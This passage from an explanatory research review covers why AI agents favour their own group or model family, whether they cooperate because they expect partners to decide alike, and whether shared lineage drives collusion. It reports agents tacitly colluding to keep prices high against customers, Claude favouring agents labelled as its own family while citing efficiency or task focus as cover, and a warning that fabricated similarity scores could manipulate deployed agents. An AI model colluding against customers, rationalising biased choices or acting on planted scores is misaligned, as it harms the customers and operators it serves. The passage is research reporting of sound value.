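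Individual decisions also suggest that the group label causes the favouritism. One Qwen3 agent trusted two partners equally, at 0.5, yet complimented the one from its own group and stayed neutral towards the other. In another case, Qwen3 justified staying neutral by saying "we are from rival groups and have no prior interaction", although the prompt contained no mention of rivalry.

Lee then removed the group labels from the list of trust scores, so agents saw only their own group and their current partner's. The gap shrank to 34% of its original size for Llama and 80% for Mistral. Lee attributes the reduction to agents seeing the labels less often. But the labelled list also let agents see which group had the better scores, so part of the original gap may have been a history effect.

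In the simulations with Falcon, the gap came entirely from lower trust in outsiders. Trust averaged about 0.67 with hidden labels. With visible labels, it stayed at 0.67 for insiders and fell to 0.62 for outsiders. The favouritism in Montrey and Shultz's model has the same form, but pooled blame is an unlikely cause here. No language model criticised or gossiped more when labels were visible. The agents mainly gave outsiders fewer compliments and more neutral replies, so there was little bad behaviour to blame anyone for.

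These agents gave up nothing by complimenting or cooperating with others. In a further condition, Lee limited each agent to two uses of the most valuable friendly actions in every ten of its turns. The gap did not grow in any model, although theories of group conflict suggest that scarcity should increase favouritism. It fell from 0.033 to 0.009 in Llama and from 0.014 to zero in OLMo, and barely changed in Falcon and Gemma. This is broadly consistent with the weaker label effect in the point-sharing task, where agents had to give up points. The comparison is loose, because compliments remained unlimited and agents in Lee's condition never had to give anything up.

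### From arbitrary groups to model families

The history effect depends on wording, particularly in smaller models. When Chen rewrote the costly task in plain prose, GPT-4.1 Mini's history effect fell from 3.77 points to −0.10. Only nine of the stronger models showed a history effect of more than 2 points under all four wordings. Each result also comes from only four to eight societies. That is enough to establish a large effect, such as GPT-4.1 Mini's under the original wording (95% confidence interval 2.95 to 4.59), but it is weaker evidence that blame does not spread at all.

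The points also differ from the parts the manufacturers trade. When an agent gives away a point, it loses one and the recipient gains one, so *b* equals *c* and two agents gain nothing by giving to each other. Nobody could repay the choices made in the tests, either. These experiments can show whom agents favour when giving means losing points, but not whether a lasting exchange that benefits both sides would break down.

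Neither Chen nor Lee tested groups based on real training lineages. All the agents in each society ran on the same model, so outsiders were as closely related to an agent as insiders were. The group names were also meaningless, whereas a model may already associate "Claude" or "GPT" with a reputation, or with itself.

Real model family names can have a large effect even when helping another agent takes away from a model's own work. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) placed five leading models in seven workplace settings and measured how often they comforted, protected or gave resources to another model. In a procurement task, Claude Opus 4.8 could give resources to another agent or concentrate on its own work. The other agent's label clearly affected this choice, but its actual model had no clear effect. Opus 4.8 gave resources to GPT-5.5 labelled as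 Opus 4.8 in 51% of cases, but to another Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5 in only 15%.

Claude rated the capabilities of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 about equally, at around 75 out of 100, so an expectation of better work does not seem to explain why it favoured the Opus label. When it gave resources to an agent labelled Claude, it usually said that it was maximising efficiency. When it refused an agent with another label, it usually said that it had to focus on its own task.

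This is a much stronger response than Opus 5.5 showed to arbitrary names in the point-sharing task. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that family names may have a stronger effect than arbitrary ones.

Not every model favours its own family. Cassel and colleagues found that Grok 4.3 treated other Grok models worse than outsiders. Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured Gemini models, but mainly in settings where helping mostly meant comforting another agent or offering assistance. Claude's bias appeared in five of the seven settings, although one of those results did not replicate.

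Claude clearly helps less when helping means leaving more of its other work undone. When it was monitoring conversations between agents, it always stepped in to stop abusive language if that would leave fewer than three other conversations unreviewed, and stepped in less often as that number rose. This result covers only the three conversations, out of six, in which the number made a difference. The experiment did not compare model families, so it cannot show whether Claude's preference for its own family would weaken if helping meant leaving more work undone.

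An agent's assigned role can affect how much it shares more than its partner's model family does. Cassel and colleagues gave Claude a task about sharing computing capacity and told it either that it was responsible for how all the agents fared or that it was responsible only for its own service. Claude gave nearly as much as it could in the first role and almost nothing in the second, whether the other agent was Opus or GPT. The difference between what it gave Opus and what it gave GPT was largest when the prompt said little about Claude's role.

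## Do AI agents cooperate because they expect to decide alike?

Many language models that defect in a single prisoner's dilemma will cooperate when told that their partner reasons much as they do, even with no history with the partner or liking for it. But some of these models also cooperate when the evidence of similarity is a series of coin tosses, so an unfounded claim of similarity can lead them to cooperate.

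### The case for treating two choices as one

Suppose two copies of the same A agent meet for a single trade. They have the same instructions and can't communicate. Any argument that persuades one will persuade the other, so either both ship sound parts or both ship old stock. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, each earns 2 if both ship sound parts and nothing if both ship old stock. An agent that cares only about its own payoff should therefore ship sound parts. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality in his 1985 book *Metamagical Themas*.

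The general form of this argument is evidential decision theory, under which an agent should judge each action by the outcome it should expect if it takes that action. If an agent's cooperating is a sign that its copy is cooperating too, that is a reason to cooperate, whether or not the agent has any influence on the copy. Supporters can point out that agents that reason this way earn 2 against their copies, while other agents earn 0. Their case also seems stronger for software than for people. Kundu and colleagues note that two AI agents may literally use the same module to make decisions, which makes it odd to insist that they decide independently.

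### The causal objection

Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action causes, and neither copy's shipment affects the other's. So, as in any single trade, an agent gets 1 more by sending old stock, whatever its partner does. This holds however closely the two choices are correlated.

One of Kundu and colleagues' test questions describes a gene that causes heart attacks and also makes people wake up late. Someone who wakes up late has reason to worry, but setting an alarm clock won't protect them. On the causal view, shared training is like the gene. It makes the two agents choose alike, but neither can improve the other's choice by changing its own. A causal theorist isn't persuaded by the evidential theorist's results either, because cooperators do well against their copies only by having generous partners, and each would have earned 3 instead of 2 by cheating.

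A causal theorist can accept that the copies will reason identically and still conclude that both will defect, because each will see that it does better by defecting, whatever the other does. An evidential theorist would reply that this assumes the result of their reasoning. While the copies are still deliberating, they could reach either conclusion, and both do better if they both cooperate.

Philosophers have not resolved the dispute. Kundu and colleagues also leave it open, because they study what language models do rather than what an ideal agent should do. They cite tests of Claude Opus 4.7 in which Anthropic found that more capable models tended to view evidential theory more favourably.

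The two theories can agree when an agent's choice influences its partner. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied such a game in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*. Each of two players submits a policy to act on its behalf, and the policies receive credible information about how different they are before they act. A policy might cooperate only if the difference is small. A player that switched to always defecting would increase the difference and lose the other's cooperation, so even a causal theorist has a reason to submit a cooperative policy. An agent has no such reason if its similarity score was fixed before it chose.

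### How similar is similar enough?

Kundu and colleagues extended the argument to agents that are only partly alike. In their similarity equilibrium, all players follow the same strategy, and a player who considers switching to another assumes that each of the others will make the same switch with probability *b* and otherwise carry on as before. The strategy is an equilibrium if, on that assumption, no switch would raise the player's expected payoff. Here *b* stands for similarity, not the benefit of cooperation as in the trading game. When *b* is 0, a player expects to switch alone, which is the usual assumption in game theory. When *b* is 1, everyone switches together, so only the best common strategy is an equilibrium.

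In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose both are cooperating and one considers defecting. With probability *b* the partner defects too, and the player gets 1. With probability 1 − *b* the partner keeps cooperating, and the player gets 3. Defecting is therefore worth

*b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 3 = 3 − 2*b*

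on average, against 2 for cooperating. It pays only when 3 − 2*b* is greater than 2, so cooperation holds from *b* = 1/2 upwards. The same threshold applies to players who are both defecting. Switching to cooperation gives 2 if the partner follows and 0 if not, or 2*b* on average, against 1 for staying put. Above 1/2, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium.

This restates the earlier condition for cooperating. If a partner matches the agent's choice with a certain probability and otherwise ignores it, the gap between *p* and *q* equals that probability. In the manufacturers' game the gap must exceed 1/3, so an A agent that accepts evidential reasoning should cooperate with any partner whose similarity to it exceeds 1/3. This threshold falls as mutual cooperation becomes more valuable. When Kundu and colleagues raised the payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5 and then to 10, without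 changing what a cooperator gives up, the threshold fell to 1/5 and then to 1/10.

### Nine models and a score

Recent models rarely cooperate in a game played once if they have no information about similarity. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in dilemmas played once, with or without step-by-step reasoning. Kundu and colleagues found the same in eight of the nine models they tested, with the exception of GPT-4o, an older model.

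They then told each model how similar its partner's decision-making was to its own, as a percentage from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They explained in the prompt that this score described how the two reason about the same strategic problem, that each was still trying to maximise its own points, and that the partner could see the score too. In an earlier version, they said only that the two were a certain percentage similar, and models interpreted this in at least three incompatible ways.

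Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B never cooperated at a score of 0% and always cooperated at a score of 100%. All six reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout, cooperating slightly more as the score rose. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, and it went back to defecting at higher scores.

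Kundu and colleagues asked each model only ten times per score, so a rate such as Claude's 70% is imprecise. But the change from never to always cooperating is too large to be sampling error.

### What the models made of the number

The models' written reasoning often follows the evidential argument closely. Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemini 3 Flash each worked out for themselves that cooperating has the higher expected payoff above 50%. At exactly 50%, where that argument favors neither choice, Kimi K2.6 cooperated in one run and defected in another. GPT-5.4 mini instead reasoned causally. Even at 100%, it compared the payoffs for each possible move by the partner, found that defecting was always better, and concluded that the partner would find the same.

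Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave this argument at 100% similarity, which may explain its odd pattern. A partner that is 80% similar could plausibly be one that usually copies the model's choice, but a partner that is 100% similar has the same reasons to defect, and a model that accepts those reasons will expect its partner to accept them too.

Some of the spread between 60% and 80% may come from different assumptions about what a partner does when it does not match. Models most often assumed that it would defect. Cooperating is then worth twice the similarity and defecting is worth 1, so the threshold is 50%. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 instead calculated that at 80% similarity cooperating was worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4. Those figures are right only if a partner that does not match does the opposite, cooperating when Claude defects. On that assumption the threshold is 75%.

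Selfish calculation seems to explain the cooperation better than goodwill. Kundu and colleagues used another model to classify the arguments in the models' reasoning. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases, while concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. However, the researchers had prompted the models to maximise their own points, which gave them little encouragement to express goodwill.

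The models also responded to changes in the game much as the theory predicts. When mutual cooperation had a higher payoff, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma came close to full cooperation at scores of only 10% to 30%. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or by 10, which leaves the threshold at 1/2, made no real difference. When the researchers let Gemini reason longer, its switch from defection to cooperation became sharper and moved close to 50%.

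Other results fit the theory less well. Some models cooperated less when the prompt called a partner "30% different" instead of "70% similar", although the two mean the same thing. Claude Haiku 4.5 defected at every difference score, and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when the prompt said that a similarity score had been computed but was not available, so they had no information about how similar the partner was.

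Adding a third player made cooperation much less common. In a game where each of three players could contribute to a shared pot, Claude stopped cooperating altogether, DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and only Gemini still cooperated at high rates when similarity was 60% or more. Kundu and colleagues suggest that models may focus on the chance that both partners will choose as they do, which is only 25% if each is 50% similar. That would be a mistake, because each contribution helps everyone whether or not the third player contributes, so the theoretical threshold for cooperating is still 50% similarity. The manufacturers' agents would avoid this problem because they deal with one partner at a time, but a group of agents sharing a budget might not.

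### Similarity from dice and coins

Kundu and colleagues invented the scores in these experiments and did not tell the models where the scores came from. In further experiments, they told five of the models that the score came from comparing both partners' answers to a particular test. Some of the tests, such as a set of problems in decision theory, seem relevant to the game, while others, such as a questionnaire that asks how much the respondent would like to drive a bus, do not. In the prompt, they described the test in detail and told the model to think hard about how much the test mattered for its decision.

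Models cooperated at about the same similarity scores whether the test covered decision theory, moral dilemmas or career interests. Claude Haiku 4.5 became more consistent once the score had a stated source, and generally cooperated at high rates when the score was 60% or above.

Two of the sources were pure chance. The prompt explained that an outside process had tossed a coin or rolled a die for each agent, that the agent's own response played no part, and that similarity meant the share of matching results. It also gave the share to expect by chance, about 49% for coins and 17% for dice. Such a score gives no information about how the partner reasons. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised this and ignored the score, though they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when it reached 100%. Gemini and Claude responded to these scores as they did to those from other sources.

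Kundu and colleagues compare this with an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who supposedly shared their birthday. They conclude that a score without evidence behind it may work only as a persuasive label. If so, a model could cooperate at a high score without having inferred anything about its partner. It may have learned from human writing that similarity is a reason to cooperate, and then produced a calculation that supports cooperating.

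A meaningless similarity score can still leave both players better off. If two models that cooperate at a score of 90% are both shown that score, each gets 2 instead of 1, even if the score was picked at random. As with Yamagishi's group heuristic in people, trusting the score helps because enough others act on it too. But a partner such as GPT-5.4 mini defects whatever the score, and gets 3 when the other player cooperates. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could use fabricated scores to manipulate deployed agents. In the manufacturers' market, a dishonest operator could do this just by announcing that its agent was 90% similar to everyone else's.

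### Models as judges of their own likeness

An agent in a real market would probably have no official similarity score and would have to judge for itself how similar another agent is. To test such judgments, Kundu and colleagues had the five models answer 150 questions from each of four tests. They showed each model another model's answers and reasoning, but not its own answers, and asked how similar the two models were. For comparison, they also calculated how often the two models' answers agreed.

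The models' own ratings of similarity were all between 62% and 99%. They depended more on the judge than on the model being judged or the subject of the test. Ratings fell when the judge saw the other model's answers without its reasoning. Many models explain their answers in a similar style, so a judge may recognise how another model argues and overlook its conclusion.

The clearest mismatch was on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, where the models' answers rarely agreed but the models still rated themselves as highly similar. Kundu and colleagues then had the models play the prisoner's dilemma with either kind of score and reported the average payoffs. These can be converted into cooperation rates because a player earns an average of 1 if everyone defects and 2 if everyone cooperates.

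| Source of similarity score | Cooperation with calculated score | Cooperation with models' own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision theory problems** | 43% | 55% |
| **Personality questions** | 71% | 63% |
| **Moral dilemmas** | 73% | 73% |
| **Humanity's Last Exam** | 2% | 62% |

On the exam questions, models that had almost always defected cooperated in most cases when allowed to judge for themselves. Letting them judge made less difference on the other tests, and it slightly reduced cooperation on the personality questions.

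Two models can give different answers to a hard mathematics problem and still play a simple game in the same way, so the score calculated from the exam may understate how alike their decisions are. The exam therefore doesn't establish that the models misjudged their similarity. GPT-5.4 mini is better evidence of misjudgement, because the other models also rated it as highly similar, although it had ignored every similarity score in the earlier tests while most of them cooperated at high scores. If GPT-5.4 mini never cooperates, the cooperation rate across all five models can't exceed 80%, so the 73% in the table means that the other four cooperated most of the time, including with a partner that didn't cooperate in return.

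### Told that they face themselves

An experimenter can also tell a model that it is playing itself, rather than giving it a percentage. Long and Teplica falsely told models this in a 20-round game where each player could contribute up to 10 points a round to a shared pot. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. They multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally, so each point contributed returned 0.8 points to each player.

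For each point a player contributes, it loses 0.2 points and its partner gains 0.8, so by the logic of the similarity equilibrium a selfish player should contribute everything if its partner is more than 25% similar. Two exact copies would each earn 16 points a round by contributing everything and 10 by contributing nothing. A model told to maximise its own payoff should therefore contribute more if it believes it is playing against itself and reasons evidentially. A model told to prioritise collective welfare should contribute everything whoever its partner is.

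In the first study, the prompts repeated the rules and the partner's name every round and asked models to explain their reasoning. In the second, Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, gave the name only once and didn't ask for reasoning. The table shows how much more each model contributed per round when the prompt called the partner by the model's own name instead of "another AI agent". Each figure is an average across the three instructions the partner could have.

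| Model | Its instructions | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | Collective welfare | −2.1 | −0.6 |
| | Own payoff | +2.1 | −0.4 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | Collective welfare | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| | Own payoff | +3.4 | 0.0 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | Collective welfare | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| | Own payoff | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| **Qwen3** | Collective welfare | −2.8 | −0.3 |
| | Own payoff | +3.4 | −0.1 |

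The first study partly supports the evidential account. Under selfish instructions, three of the four models gave 2 to 3.5 points more when told they were playing against themselves. But the account doesn't explain why GPT-4o and Qwen3 gave less when told this under instructions to care about collective welfare. Long and Teplica suggest that these models may have been wary of a partner as capable as themselves.

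Across all 36 combinations of model and instructions, the average size of the difference fell from 1.8 points in the first study to 0.4 in the second, and the direction reversed in 14 of them. Long and Teplica describe the changes as conserved and slightly less pronounced, which seems generous. Because they changed the wording, the reminders and the request for reasoning together, it isn't clear which change mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 reacted oddly to the reminders, remarking in one game on the "SEVENTH reminder" that it was playing Claude Sonnet 4.

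The prompts also gave each model its partner's name but not its own. GPT-4o could therefore read that it would play GPT-4o without realising that its partner was the same model. Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed almost no preference for its own name until a prompt stated which model it was. Some of the differences could be reactions to the partner's name rather than to playing a copy.

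In a third study, four real copies of a model played together with identical instructions and the reworded prompts. When they knew who the others were, Claude Sonnet 4 with collective instructions and Qwen3 with selfish instructions each gave up to 2.5 points more. For Claude, this was the opposite of the result in both earlier studies. Llama 4 with selfish instructions gave less, and GPT-4o's differences were not significant. Being told "this is you" affects how these models play, but no one could have predicted the direction from the argument about copies.

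### Similarity inferred from a record

Agents can also infer from each other's past actions that they are alike. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report that agents built on large AI models consistently settle into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas if they plan optimally, although standard theory predicts defection. This is compatible with the consistent defection that Tewolde and colleagues found, because their games were single-shot, so the models had no past actions to infer similarity from.

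Meulemans and colleagues base their explanation on how these agents make predictions. A language model predicts its own next actions and its partner's in the same way, as parts of one continuing text, whereas standard theory treats an agent's own choice as separate from the world it predicts. They therefore model the language model as an "embedded" agent, which is uncertain about how it makes its own decisions and how others make theirs. When such an agent considers cooperating, it learns something about how it decides. If the record suggests that its partner decides in the same way, it also learns something about the partner.

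The mathematics comes from *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), in which several of the same researchers proved that embedded agents in repeated games come close to a new kind of equilibrium. This equilibrium takes account of functional similarity, meaning how alike the agents' behavior is, whatever they are made of. The paper contrasts this result with earlier ones about agents that treat their own choices as separate from the world.

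A few matching choices could be enough for an agent to expect a gain from cooperating. If an A agent thinks there is a 10% chance that a new partner decides exactly as it does, three matching choices raise that chance to 47%, and four raise it to 64%. This assumes that the choices of a partner who decides independently match the agent's half the time by luck. The agent would need three matches in the manufacturers' game, where the threshold is 1/3, and four in the game that Kundu and colleagues used.

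Matching choices are weaker evidence that two agents reason alike if the agents have been playing each other. Two agents that copy each other's last move will soon match perfectly, however differently they reason. Kundu and colleagues describe two kinds of record that Meulemans and colleagues gave their agents: the complete history of play between the two agents, and a record of how each had played separately against the same third parties. The second kind avoids the problem because neither agent was responding to the other.

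An agent that infers that a partner decides as it does could use that inference in a situation neither has met before, or with a partner it has never traded with. By contrast, Montrey and Shultz's agents learn only that a partner tends to cooperate when they do, and they have to learn this again for each partner and each kind of game. An agent that infers similarity could also reach the same conclusion about a B agent as about an A agent, so this kind of cooperation follows family lines only to the extent that family members behave alike.

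### Is it the self that matters, or the reasoning?

If models cooperate with supposed copies because they expect the same decision, they should cooperate just as much with a stranger they expect to decide the same way. Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026), in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, tested this on seven leading models in a study covering more than 200,000 decisions. They told models whether the partner would reach the same conclusion, and separately varied whether the partner was the same model. When told that the partner's choices would match theirs, models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy. The researchers conclude that what looks like self-recognition in these games comes from expecting correlated choices, not from shared identity.

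This is the best evidence that decision similarity is a separate cause of cooperation. It may also explain why Long and Teplica's results were unstable. Their prompts told the model who its partner was but not whether the two would choose alike, and the model could reasonably doubt that they would because it did not know the partner's instructions. Averages can hide large differences between models, though. Za and colleagues found that the same instruction to be rational had opposite effects on different model families.

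An agent that expects its partner to decide as it does may be wrong about the partner. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) examined how models act in acausal interactions, where agents influence each other without communication or any other causal action. A commenter replied that different models need more than a tendency towards superrational reasoning to cooperate, and that the other capabilities required may be quite advanced. Copies with the same instructions can rely on being the same, but an A agent that trades with a B agent has to predict how its partner reasons, including whether the partner will expect it to reason superrationally.

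### Neither outgroup homogeneity nor affection

Believing that outsiders resemble one another, which is outgroup homogeneity, is different from expecting them to decide as you do. An A agent might know that all B agents run identical software, and so correctly see them as alike, without knowing whether any of them will choose as it does. If it then learned that one B agent would, it could infer the same about the rest and should cooperate with all of them. In that case, seeing outsiders as alike would help them.

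Expecting to match and pooled blame also affect behaviour differently. Agents that expect to match can favour each other even if they trade only once, and similarity scores raised cooperation from almost nothing. Pooled blame does damage only after repeated trades, and its only effect is to reduce cooperation with outsiders. In the manufacturers' market, A agents that expected to match would treat one another better than they had treated anyone before, and their treatment of B agents might not change at all.

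Expecting to decide alike is harder to distinguish from a liking for one's own kind, because both lead an agent to favour relatives from the start. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) separates an agent's general propensity to cooperate from conditions that make cooperation easier, and notes that similarity can provide those conditions without the propensity. An agent that expects its partner to choose as it does may not care about the partner at all. Cassel and colleagues looked instead for welfare regard, which they define as considering how one's actions might benefit or harm another for its own sake, though they caution that behaviour can show only the appearance of it. Claude Opus 4.8 showed more apparent welfare regard towards agents that expressed more distress. An agent's distress is a reason to help it, but doesn't indicate how it will choose in a prisoner's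 dilemma.

*Cooperation without kindness or strategy*, an online essay, describes a thought experiment that could help test why an agent cooperates. An agent in a prisoner's dilemma learns that its perfect clone has already cooperated. It gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If it had planned to cooperate only because its own choice was evidence about the clone's, it no longer has that reason, because it now knows what the clone did. An agent that cares about the clone, or counts the clone's payoff as its own, still has a reason to cooperate. Some superrational reasoners would also cooperate, because the clone faced the same choice and they think they should stick to whatever policy is best for both, so cooperating here does not prove that an agent cares about the clone. An agent that defects here but cooperates when both choose simultaneously was probably cooperating because it expected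 the clone to make the same choice.

The second movers in Simpson's experiment knew what their partner had done and still favoured their own group. Expecting to decide alike cannot explain this, so at least some human favouritism has another source. An experimenter could run the same test on an agent from family A by showing it the partner's shipment before it chose its own, once with a partner from family A and once with a partner from family B. If the agent still favoured its own family, something other than an expected match would have to be the cause.

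## Does shared lineage lead to collusion against others?

AI agents can collude against customers and operators, but the documented cases give little evidence that shared lineage is the cause. Agents from different developers have colluded about as readily as copies of one model. Where shared lineage does seem to help agents collude, it is probably because related models behave alike, which they can do without favoring one another.

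Favouritism becomes collusion only if a third party loses by it. Collusion matters most when it persists, because an operator can correct a brief episode. Lasting joint conduct of this kind can have several causes. Each agent may have an incentive, because it earns more while the arrangement holds. Agents may copy what others have done or repeat what they did themselves. They may make correlated choices, because similar models respond similarly to the same situation. Or they may prefer their own group. Only this preference would be favouritism, though shared lineage could also cause correlated choices.

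### Copies that set prices

Most of the research concerns sellers that keep prices high without communicating. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), agents whose prompt led them to give more weight to the risk of price wars punished a rival's price cuts more harshly and kept prices higher. This fits the incentive explanation, since a seller that expects punishment has a selfish reason not to undercut.

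Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how much such collusion depends on the sellers being alike. Most of their sellers ran on a 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, and each product cost $1 to make. With two sellers, the competitive price, where neither could earn more by changing its price alone, was about $1.47. A monopolist would have charged about $1.92. The table shows average prices over ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

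| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| **Two patient copies** | 22% |
| **Two short-sighted copies** | About 0% |
| **One patient and one short-sighted copy** | 10% |
| **Two copies, one unable to see its rival's past prices** | 7% |
| **One patient agent and one Q-learning program** | 2% to 8% |
| **A larger and a smaller model, both patient** | 21% |

Patient sellers were told to value each round's profit at 95% of the previous round's, while short-sighted sellers were told to consider only the current round. Two short-sighted copies charged the competitive price, so shared lineage was not enough for collusion. Giving two copies of the same model different instructions or different information also cut the price increase by more than half.

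The payoffs of the trading game help explain why patience and information matter. Suppose two agents each earn 2 a week while they cooperate. An agent that cheats earns 3 that week and nothing afterwards, because its partner stops cooperating. If the agent values each week's payoff at a fraction δ of the previous week's, continued cooperation is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ), which is at least 3 when δ is 1/3 or more. If the partner notices cheating only with probability ρ, δ must be at least 1/(1 + 2ρ), by the formula that Keppo and colleagues use. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the threshold rises to 2/3. The calculation is the same whether or not the partners are related.

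The last two rows of the table are weaker evidence about lineage than they seem. A Q-learning program learns by trial and error which price earns most in each situation, and it isn't a language model. The larger and smaller models are related, since both are Qwen-based versions of DeepSeek's R1. Paired with each other, they took an average of 458 rounds to settle on a price, compared with 195 for two copies of the larger model, but the price was almost the same. Keppo and colleagues never paired language models from unrelated families.

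Collusion between copies of one model seems less fragile than the published percentages suggest. Those percentages put prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. But they all use the competitive price for two sellers, and that price falls as more sellers compete. With four sellers it is about $1.33, according to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), which uses the same simulated market. Four copies charged about 23% more than that, a markup similar to that of two copies. Five copies never settled on a stable price, but with the same correction their average price was still at least 15% above the competitive level.

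### Sellers from different developers

Lee's experiment tested directly whether sellers need to come from the same family to collude. Each market had four sellers, which set prices for 200 rounds. The sellers ran on the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI. They could see one another's prices but could not communicate, and their prompts did not identify their rivals' models. Lee scored each market from 0, where sellers earn the competitive profit, to 1, where they earn the monopoly profit. In the table, one-model markets have four copies of the same model, and two-model markets have two copies of each.

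| | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini** | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| **Claude** | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.33 | −0.04 |
| **DeepSeek** | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.24 | −0.11 |
| **GPT** | 0.35 | −0.04 | −0.11 | −0.15 |

The most collusive market combined Gemini and Claude. Markets with one model averaged a collusion score of 0.40 and markets with two averaged 0.36, so mixing models made little difference. Which models were used mattered far more. GPT sellers scored below zero, mostly because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away, so the low score did not reflect a benefit to customers.

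A market with one seller from each developer scored only 0.02. Lee attributes this to the market having just one Gemini seller, since Gemini sellers started with the highest prices and pulled other sellers' prices up. But this was also the only market in which no seller had a copy of itself, which might also have contributed to the low score. A market with one Gemini seller and three copies of another model would help separate the two explanations.

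These markets are a poor place to look for a group preference. A seller sets one price for everybody, so it can't favor related rivals. Charging more helps all of them. In the mixed markets, the benefit went mainly to outsiders. Gemini sellers kept prices high, but the competing DeepSeek and Claude sellers undercut them by a few cents and earned more.

The results do show that collusion does not require a shared lineage, and an experiment with another kind of market supports the same conclusion. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents decide how much of several products to make. The agents could collude by dividing the market, each specialising in different products. On a scale from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion), pairs of copies averaged 2.98 and pairs from different developers averaged 3.22. With 45 runs of each kind,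 this gap could easily be chance, but it does not support the idea that agents with a shared lineage collude more.

Buying agents from several developers therefore does not reliably protect customers. Instructions alone may not work either. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment, telling agents not to collude lowered the average only from 3.10 to 3.02, while automatic fines and other penalties lowered it to 1.82. In Keppo and colleagues' market, by contrast, a simple instruction to avoid collusion lowered the prices of two patient GPT-5-mini sellers from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it. An instruction may work better when it is obvious how to obey it, as it is for a seller that can lower its price.

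### Why similar models need no preference

Copies of a model often make the same choice even when nothing encourages them to. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a number. Some were rewarded only for giving a valid answer, others for giving the same answer as a partner, and others for giving a different answer from their partner. The table shows how often two people, or two copies of a model, gave the same answer.

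| Goal | People | Copies of a model |
|---|---|---|
| **Any valid answer** | 14% | 58% |
| **Same answer as partner** | 31% | 72% |
| **Different answer from partner** | 4% | 27% |

The copies' 58% agreement is purely correlated choice, because they had no reason to match and no partner to favour. Different models also agreed 36% of the time when any answer would do, less often than copies but far more often than people. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) studies the same ability across more than 20 models and relates it to focal points.

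In a naming game, telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed what it wrote about the partner but had little effect on how often the two agreed. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, information about similarity can strongly affect cooperation. A model in a naming game already has every reason to match its partner, so knowing that the partner is a copy gives it no extra motive.

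The same tendency could produce collusion in a market. In Lee's experiment, every Gemini seller in every run opened at exactly $3.00 and every Claude seller at exactly $2.50, both above the monopoly price of $2.05. The hardest part of colluding without communication is finding a price that all the sellers can keep to, and four copies of the same model that start at the same high price have already found one. They then only need to stop cutting prices early enough. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude sellers responded to a new undercut by cutting their own prices only about one time in five.

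This is hard to reconcile with the idea that threats of punishment held prices up, at least in the later rounds. Some Gemini markets are even stronger evidence of correlated choice. In four of the 20 runs, all four copies stayed at $3.00, where each earned less than half of what it would have under competition. The copies described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. A seller following its incentives would have cut its price, and one that cared about its relatives would have had no reason to keep them all at a price that hurt them.

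Similarity can also make collusion harder. Two agents that want to divide a market have to choose different products, and copies are worse at this than agents that differ. In the market that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used, the firms had different costs, which gave each an obvious product to specialise in. Without that difference, two copies might pick the same product, while agents from different families might do better. Whether shared lineage helps agents collude therefore depends partly on whether they need to make the same choice or different ones.

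### Likeness inside the model

Family names are only a rough guide to how alike two models are. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) gave the same texts to 23 open-weight models from eight families and measured how similarly each pair represented the texts internally. Pairs from the same family were usually more alike, but the least similar pair was two sizes of Gemma 3.

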